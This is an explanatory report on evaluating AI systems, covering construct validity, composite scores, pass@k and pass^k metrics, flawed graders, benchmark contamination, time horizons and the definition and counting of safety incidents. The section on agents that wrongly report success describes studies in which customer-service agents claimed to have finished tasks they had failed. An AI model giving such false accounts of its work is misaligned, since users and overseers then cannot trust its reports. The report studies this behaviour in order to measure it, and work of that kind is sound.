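# Multi-metric evaluation of AI reasoning systems and the validity of composite scores

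## What do a metric, a benchmark and a composite score claim to measure?

Multi-metric evaluation means judging an AI system on several qualities at once, such as how often it finishes the tasks people give it, how often it causes harm, how well it reasons about time and how far its users trust it. Evaluators turn each quality into a number. Many then merge the numbers into one composite score, because a single figure is easier to rank and advertise than four. Regulators are also interested in test results. The EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments that use "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). Psychologists faced the same difficulties more than a century ago, when they began to put numbers on intelligence, and most of the vocabulary below comes from their field, psychometrics.

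One example runs through everything that follows. It is invented. Three AI systems have gone through the same four tests, with these results:

| System (invented data) | Tasks completed | Incidents per 1,000 tasks | Accuracy on temporal reasoning | Mean trust rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 72% | 5.0 |
| C | 70% | 2 | 85% | 4.4 |

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm. Temporal reasoning is reasoning about the order, length and timing of events.

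### From a construct to a score

A construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure, such as reasoning or safety. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the evaluator defines it, picks tasks that should reveal it, and chooses a metric, which is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric and a procedure for running them. A composite score is one number computed from several metrics or benchmarks, which are called its components.

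*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces most of this chain for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the answer key. Turning the graded answers into a benchmark score takes further choices, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) separates into selecting the items, scoring each one and aggregating the results. Ordinary accuracy is a familiar set of these choices, in which the evaluator selects every item, scores each 0 or 1 and takes the mean.

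Every link can fail. Some constructs, such as harmlessness, have no agreed definition, so two teams can build quite different tests under the same name. The American psychologist Samuel Messick named two ways the tasks can go wrong, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies them to tests of people working with AI. Under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. Multiple-choice questions from medical exams, for example, cover only a small part of what doctors do. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also depend on something other than the construct. GSM8K problems, for example, also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the benchmark's creators gave their model a calculator to keep arithmetic errors from affecting the result.

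The choice of items matters even when each item is sound. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The metric can also mark down a model that solves a puzzle but presents the solution in the wrong format. If the questions were in a model's training data, the model may be repeating answers it has already seen. Models did markedly worse on a fresh set of problems similar to GSM8K, probably because GSM8K questions were in their training data.

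A composite score has all these faults and others of its own. It may combine weakly related qualities, and a high score on one component can offset a low score on another, which is called compensation.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Classical test theory, the oldest formal account, writes an observed score O as the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

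O = T + E

Random errors tend to cancel, so a longer test usually gives a steadier score, but it does not reduce errors that always push the score in the same direction. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers will score high every time it is tested, and the evaluator will learn very little about its reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators want a reliable estimate of a capability, and that a reliable benchmark is only a means to that end.

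Validity concerns what people conclude from a score. Early testers treated it as a correlation and considered a test valid for whatever it predicted. Messick argued in 1989 that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of scores. On this view, "a valid benchmark" is misleading shorthand because it leaves out the interpretation and use. The Apgar score for newborn babies shows why this matters. The American doctor Virginia Apgar proposed it in 1952 as a quick way to see which babies needed help with breathing. Later studies found that it did not predict specific neurological outcomes in babies born at term, but *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* notes that nobody had intended it for that use. Those findings are not evidence against using the score to identify babies who need help with breathing.

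Michael Kane, another American measurement theorist, turned Messick's idea into a procedure in 2013. Whoever relies on a score sets out the steps from the observed performance to the decision, then defends each step. Take System A's 70% on temporal reasoning:

- Scoring: did the graders mark the answers correctly?
- Generalisation: would A get about 70% on other questions of the same kind?
- Extrapolation: does A handle real calendars and contracts about as well as it handles test questions?
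- Decision: is that good enough to let A book a company's travel?

A large, well-sampled test supports generalisation but not extrapolation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, adds that more general conclusions need more evidence. The claim "A answered 70% of these questions correctly" needs little more than a check of the grading, while "A reasons well about time" needs far more evidence.

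The psychometrician Denny Borsboom rejects this approach. As Truong and Koyejo (2025) present his view in *AI Measurement Science*, a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A test is therefore either valid or not, and evidence only affects what we know about its validity. If AI systems have no single attribute corresponding to "general reasoning ability", no test can validly measure it, however well the test predicts. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the two accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's defining validity and Kane's describing how to establish it. But they can lead to different conclusions about composites. A sum of tasks completed and user trust corresponds to no hidden attribute of the system, so it cannot be valid by Borsboom's definition, although a buyer could still use Kane's approach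 to defend it as a basis for a particular purchase.

### What averaging assumes

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. For example, 20°C is as far above 10°C as 10°C is above 0°C, but it is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale has a true zero, so System A's rate of 8 incidents per 1,000 tasks is eight times System B's rate of 1.

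Trust ratings from 1 to 7 are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise. The step from 2 to 3 may not represent as much trust as the step from 6 to 7, but averaging the ratings treats the two steps as equal. Suppose three users rate one assistant 4, 4 and 4, and another 2, 2 and 7. The first assistant has the higher mean, 4 against about 3.7. If we relabel the top of the scale 10 instead of 7, the ratings stay in the same order, but the second assistant's mean rises to about 4.7 and overtakes the first's. The medians stay at 4 and 2, because a median uses only the order. A comparison of mean ratings is safe if it gives the same result under any reasonable relabelling that keeps the order, but researchers rarely check this.

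Percentages look safer. As a count of questions answered, accuracy is on a ratio scale. As a measure of the ability behind the answers, it is something weaker. In the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory (a family of models that place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale), the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability θ minus difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

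If all the questions are equally hard, moving from 50% to 60% correct takes a gain of about 0.41 units of ability, while moving from 90% to 95%, a smaller rise in accuracy, takes about 0.75. Truong and Koyejo show that the total number of correct answers holds all the information about ability if the Rasch model fits the data. If some questions separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others, the total loses some of that information. *Why questionnaire scores are not measures*, written for rehabilitation medicine, calls raw totals "only a rough and often misleading approximation to true measures".

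### Two kinds of composite

Composites come in two kinds, and the evidence that supports one can be beside the point for the other.

In a reflective composite, one underlying trait produces all the components. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of melancholia, which causes low mood, tiredness and poor sleep. Each component yᵢ equals λᵢη + εᵢ, where η is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects that component and εᵢ is error. Because the components share a cause, they should correlate. They are also roughly interchangeable, so dropping one should not change what the score means. Adding them up is sensible because the errors tend to cancel, and elaborate weights make little difference.

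In a formative composite, by contrast, the components jointly make up the thing being measured. Job loss, divorce and a death in the family add up to life stress, but we don't expect them to happen to the same people. The components may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. The model is η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ, where η is the thing being measured, each γ is the contribution of one component x, and ζ is whatever the list leaves out. Dropping a component changes what the score measures.

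To work out a newborn's Apgar score, a doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. A total of 7 or more suggests good condition. Fava, Sonino and Guidi (2025), in *Measuring clinical findings*, describe it as a pioneering example of a type of clinical index whose components need not be similar or reflect a single underlying dimension. The five signs tend to move together in practice, since heart rate affects colour and tone, but the score doesn't depend on this.

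Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, object that "formative" covers two different things. Divorce has some real effect on stress, which researchers can try to estimate. In other cases the composite is nothing more than a weighted sum, and its weights are a matter of convenience. A score that adds task completion, safety and trust looks like a weighted sum of that sort. No experiment will discover the true weight of safety in it, because the people who build the score have to decide how much safety matters to them. (How they might decide is the subject of "How should scores be weighted and combined?")

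A reflective composite should first be checked for correlations among its components, and weak ones count heavily against it. These correlations can't show whether a formative composite is valid. Its developers have to show that the components cover the definition, that the weights suit the purpose and that the total predicts the outcome people use it for. *Assessing the postnatal condition* (Mense, Nögel and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of prediction in 2,093 newborns, using a revised Apgar score. It compared each sign at one minute with the number of resuscitation measures the baby was receiving at five minutes. Skin colour correlated only weakly with that number (0.21), while the other four signs correlated more strongly (0.44 to 0.52). Heart rate, reflexes and chest movement alone predicted the rare, drastic interventions about as well as all five signs together. For this purpose,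 giving colour the same two points as heart rate is hard to defend. Most of the babies were very premature and all were at high risk, so the result may not apply to ordinary births.

Adding the scores together also loses information. Five signs with three levels each can form 243 patterns, but the Apgar total has only 11 values. Some methodologists would abandon formative measurement because they think such aggregates have no stable empirical meaning and are not coherent. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* defends them as aggregates that researchers tailor and that have proper uses. That defence seems right, but it obliges anyone who publishes a total to say what they tailored it for.

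An average of several mathematics and logic benchmarks can naturally be read as reflective, meaning that a single reasoning ability underlies all the scores. Correlations between the benchmarks can then support or undermine that reading (see "Do different metrics measure different things?"). Merging the four columns of the table would give a formative composite, whose components need not correlate, since a system that finishes more tasks will not necessarily cause fewer incidents. The common mistake is to build a formative composite but interpret it as reflective, by calling the system with the highest total "the most capable".

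### How often benchmark authors define what they measure

Bean and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on current practice. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts read those 522, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and coded each for its construct, tasks, metric and claims.

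Definitions were the papers' weak point. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the papers therefore had either a contested definition or none, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a later critique, accordingly reports the share as more than half. The raw counts in the review's appendix differ somewhat, with 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, so the share of definitions that were contested can only be given as about half.

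Authors described their construct as a combination of sub-abilities in 61.2% of the benchmarks and as a single whole in 36.5%. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, included recognising a user's intent and producing structured output. Most of the authors who described a combination measured the sub-abilities separately, which at least lets readers see more than the total score. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to.

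Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a difference in scores is real or due to chance. For example, on a test of 100 questions, a system that scores 72% has answered only two more questions correctly than one that scores 70%.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and its papers stop at 2024, before much of the recent work on agents. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of contested definitions is therefore probably a rougher estimate than the share of papers with statistical tests, because coders had to judge whether a definition was contested but could mostly see whether a paper reported tests.

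## When does a completed task count as a success?

In the invented table, System A completes 90% of its tasks, System B 80% and System C 70%. Each figure depends on how many attempts the evaluator gave the system and how the evaluator counted them, and on how a person or program judged whether the finished work was good enough. A change in either the treatment of attempts or the judging can change which system comes first.

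### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a system solves a given task with probability p each time it tries, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

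Pass@k counts a task as a success if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it suits a user who can recognise a right answer, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. Pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed, which matters more at an airline's refund desk, where each customer gets one attempt and nobody checks the result.

A system with a pass@1 of 70% can have a pass^8 anywhere from about 6% to 70%, depending on the mix of easy and hard tasks. At the low end, every attempt at every task has an independent 70% chance of success, so pass^8 is 0.7^8, or about 6%, and pass@8 is above 99.9%. At the high end, the system always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, so pass^8 and pass@8 are both 70%. One run of the benchmark can't distinguish these two systems.

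Real systems fall in between. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If we suppose that it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its pass@1 was 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. Raising 50% to the eighth power would have given 0.4%. (METR runs each task six times, so "always" is a little generous. An agent with a 90% chance on a task gets six out of six about half the time.)

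The chance that a single attempt succeeds (pass@1) doesn't determine the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed (pass^k), and the two metrics can rank systems differently. Suppose System A has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, while System B always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. A's pass^8 is then 43% and B's is 80%. B is better for unattended work, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. A is better if someone can easily check the results and request another attempt, because it will eventually solve nearly every task.

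A fair comparison therefore needs repeated runs of each task, with at least k runs to estimate pass^k without further assumptions. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k of the c successful runs, divided by the number of ways to pick k of all n runs. With six successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. Squaring 60% gives 36%, which is too high because it includes pairs that count the same successful run twice.

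### Partial credit and all-or-nothing grading

Most real tasks have several requirements. A system's partial-credit score is the share of requirements it meets, while its score under an all-criteria-met rubric is zero unless it meets every one. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a system has a 95% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its average partial-credit score is 95%, but it passes the strict rubric only about 60% of the time.

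Partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which helps developers see progress. But it also lets successful steps compensate for a serious error, so an agent can score well for executing nine steps correctly even if it sends the refund to the wrong account. Strict scoring prevents this by requiring the agent to meet every requirement, but a single unfair requirement is then enough to fail an otherwise correct solution. Software benchmarks mostly use strict scoring, and unfair requirements are a recurring problem in them.

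### Time horizons

METR measures an agent's success by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent's own working time is usually several times shorter.

For most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

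P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve resembles the Rasch model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), so it depends on the same two numbers and is not separate evidence. One of the measure's creators explains in a METR note on its limits that better results on long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon by flattening the curve. According to the same note, 99% horizons can't yet be measured, because that would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of tasks were broken, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

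The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can require different amounts of improvement, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

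By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

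The growth trend in time horizons is much more reliable than any one model's horizon. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). Correcting a statistical mistake then cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human task times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. A buyer can therefore rely on the claim that horizons are growing fast, but not on a 20% difference between two models.

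The November update also included tasks that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A one-week horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a week of work like designing evaluations.

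### What a bad grader does to a score

All these measures take the grader's verdict as given. A grader can pass bad work or reject good work. If a system's true success rate is s, and the grader rejects a share a of its good work and passes a share b of its bad work, the system's score is

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If a grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 10% of incorrect work, System A's true success rate of 90% is measured as 82%, and System B's 80% as 74%. A still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 8. If the grader instead rejects 20% of A's correct work, perhaps because A solves problems in unusual ways, and B's error rates stay the same, A's score drops to 73% and it falls behind B.

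Programs that grade by fixed rules accept some failures and reject some successes, and they repeat these mistakes consistently. One common rule marks an answer correct if it contains the right word, so it would accept "The capital of France is not Paris but Madrid." *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar faults in the programs that score simulated robots. One program passed a robot that had been told to shake a bottle but only lifted it 3 centimetres. Another rejected two correctly lifted bottles because they weren't at the centre of the table, although the instruction hadn't mentioned the centre.

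Song and colleagues went through 142 robot tasks and found 61 such defects: 40 let incomplete work pass and 21 rejected valid work. These counts are not error rates, because they were looking for faults. Their repairs give a better idea of the effect on scores. When they ran the corrected graders on the same robot runs, up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a given system changed.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

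The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch counts as a success only if it passes every test in a set the model has not seen.

A patch that passes the tests can still be rejected, because a maintainer, one of the people who run the software project, has to agree to merge it into the code. In March 2026 METR reported an experiment in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 of the 500 problems. The agents used five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged,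 and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 68%, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

On that scale, the benchmark's pass rates averaged 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points higher without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They often objected to poor code quality, such as a failure to follow the project's conventions, but some patches broke other code or did not fix the problem.

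The maintainers rated the human patches, on average, about 90% of the way to something they would merge, but accepted only 68% of them. Partial credit and a strict rule can therefore produce quite different scores for the same work. Because the maintainers may have been too strict, METR also tried a softer standard, counting any patch they rated at least 80% of the way there. The models' scores were still about half of their benchmark scores.

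The agents had only one try, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after comments, so METR does not claim that agents are unable to write code that maintainers would accept. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and exaggerate the adjusted gap. The study covers one benchmark and no model newer than Sonnet 4.5. There were signs that the gap was widening by 9.6 points a year, but these signs largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

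### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The same tests also reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem's tests, for example, import a function named get_annotation that the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

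OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% applies only to those problems. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model named a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software release that had introduced it.

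METR found little evidence of unfair tests, but this doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding. The maintainers in METR's experiment also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found the tests wrong on only 1 of the 27 problems. A sample of 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and OpenAI counted faulty problems, while METR counted valid patches that the tests rejected. If tests reject valid patches more often than they did in METR's sample, its 24-point gap is somewhat too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

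OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, so broken tasks could raise scores as well as lower them.

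### Wrong verdicts on computer-use agents

Agents that operate websites and desktop software are harder to grade, because most tasks can be completed correctly in several ways. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run. Two groups of people then judged 104 of them, made up of all the runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of the others.

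They concluded that 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of failures, the agent had done the job but the grader rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from none in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, to 21.7% on WebArena and AssistantBench.

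Dong and colleagues examined only failed runs, so they could not find runs that had wrongly passed. On a benchmark where an agent scores 60%, giving it credit for 10.7% of its failures would raise the score to about 64%. Removing credit for wrongly passed runs could cancel that gain or bring the score below 60%.

### Agents that wrongly report success

In ordinary use there is often no grader, and people rely on the agent's own report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often that report is false. The study used 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, which compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. The agent told the customer that it had done the job in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks. About 6% of all runs ended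 in a false claim of success.

False claims may have been so rare in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer can check the state of things independently. Telecom was the only domain where this was possible, so the difference could have other causes. Advani found a much higher rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, where agents made false claims in 75.8% of failed runs. That figure covers only runs in which the agent had explicitly recorded success or failure, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

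Asking another language model to check did not help much. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best judge scored 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, while a simple program that weighed the words in the transcript reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages whether or not the agent had done the work. (Judges of open-ended quality come up in "Which qualities resist being turned into numbers?")

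A correct final state can also be misleading. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on the earlier τ-bench involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check.

### Do the errors multiply?

Tasks, simulated users and graders can all be faulty at once. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a formula for the combined damage:

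V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the tasks match the ability the evaluator wants to measure, V₂ is how well results from simulated users agree with those from real users, and V₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% is left. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and assumes that the three kinds of failure are independent.

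That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose each V is the share of test items that a stage leaves sound. If faults fall on items independently, 42% of the items have no faults from any of the three stages. If faults fall on the same items, as they might when a vague task causes errors in both the simulated user and the grader, as many as 70% have none. If they always fall on different items, only 25% have none. The smallest V is the only upper limit that holds in every case.

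It is also unclear what the product of V₁, V₂ and V₃ measures, because Caban derives V₁ from a distance between two distributions of tasks and defines V₂ as a correlation and V₃ as a coefficient of agreement between raters. The three quantities are even harder to estimate. For τ-bench, Caban takes a V₁ of 0.62 from the finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, but the V₂ of 0.88 comes from retail tasks. V₃ is undefined for a grader that follows a fixed rule, because there is no second rater to compare it with. Caban therefore calculates no total for any real benchmark.

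The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. It is a good reason to ask for the error at each stage, but a buyer could not tell from a V_total of 0.42 whether a score of 80% is too high or too low.

### Reliability as several numbers

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They split an agent's reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

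| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate; confidence is higher for successes than for failures; Brier score, which combines the two |
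| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the violations that do occur |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Of the two 70% systems above, the one with a 70% chance of success on every task would score 0.16, and the one that always solves the same tasks would score 1. A system that always fails would also score 1, because the metric deliberately excludes accuracy. With only five runs per task, as in this study, the metric also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. One that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

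Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA (general assistance) and τ-bench (customer service). Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the user rephrased the request. Recent models' confidence matched their success rate clearly better than earlier models' did, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which particular tasks they had failed.

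Faulty grading also affected these metrics. Earlier auditors had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. Predictability rose noticeably on the cleaned set, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. But 26 tasks are few for comparing 15 models, and the team ran agents in only one way on each benchmark.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent in an average, so they treat safety as a hard constraint, which this report calls a gate. To compute the safety score, they multiply the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25 and high-severity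 ones as 1. Lower severity can therefore still offset a larger number of violations. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four low-severity ones. A gate on high-severity violations alone would better suit someone who mainly fears a catastrophe.

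## What is a safety incident, and how is its rate estimated?

Most people would call it an incident if an agent paid a refund into the wrong account. They may disagree about whether to count an agent that tries to do this and fails, or one that pays the right person without first reading the refund policy. In the invented table, System A has 8 incidents per 1,000 tasks, System B has 1 and System C has 2. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing which of these events the evaluator counted.

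### Incidents, hazards and violations

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and harm to property includes financial loss. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss is a hazard.

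The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the Act does not define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one. The guidance gives misclassifications and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but the OECD would count these only if they caused harm. Under the guidance, a hospital stay is serious enough to qualify, but a breach of fundamental rights qualifies only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale.

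Providers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to report serious incidents. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

Benchmarks can also count broken rules, whether or not any harm follows. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as adhering to policy if it looks up the policy before it acts. This measure can differ from the incident rate, because an agent might skip the lookup and still happen to do the right thing, or read the policy, misunderstand it and cause an incident.

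Suppose the evaluators go back through the logs of the three invented systems and count four kinds of event:

| Events per 1,000 tasks (invented data) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted without reading the policy | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Near misses | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious incidents | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B has the best record on incidents but the worst on policy violations and near misses. C is best on every row except incidents. Near misses are more common than incidents, so a test of a given size measures them more precisely, but they predict harm only if the same failures lead to both. In B's case, something usually stops a near miss from becoming an incident, and a buyer should find out whether that protection is part of B or part of the test.

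Akshathala and colleagues found that task completion can hide faults in how an agent works. They tested agents that manage cloud computing services, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in simulated scenarios with three runs each. In one scenario, the agent had to block public access to stored files that contained sensitive data. It succeeded every time and always looked up the policy, but it ran the required checks before acting only 33% of the time and never looked up what else depended on the files. In another scenario, the agent had to cut costs by shutting down underused servers. Its policy adherence was only 33%, and it completed no runs because it stopped to ask for permission. The completion metric treats this as a failure, although many server owners would want the agent to ask first.

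### Per task, per step, per hour or per user

A rate also needs a denominator, which reliability engineers call exposure. Suppose B and C each did 1,000 tasks, but C took more steps, worked for longer and served more people:

| Exposure (invented data) | B | C | B's incident rate | C's incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| Steps | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 0.5 per 10,000 |
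| Hours | 50 | 200 | 2 per 100 | 1 per 100 |
| Users | 100 | 500 | 10 per 1,000 | 4 per 1,000 |

B has half of C's incident rate per task, but twice C's rate per step and per hour. A buyer with a fixed amount of work should use the rate per task, because an agent can lower its rate per step by adding unnecessary, harmless steps. The rate per hour suits an agent that runs continuously, such as one that watches a computer network for attacks.

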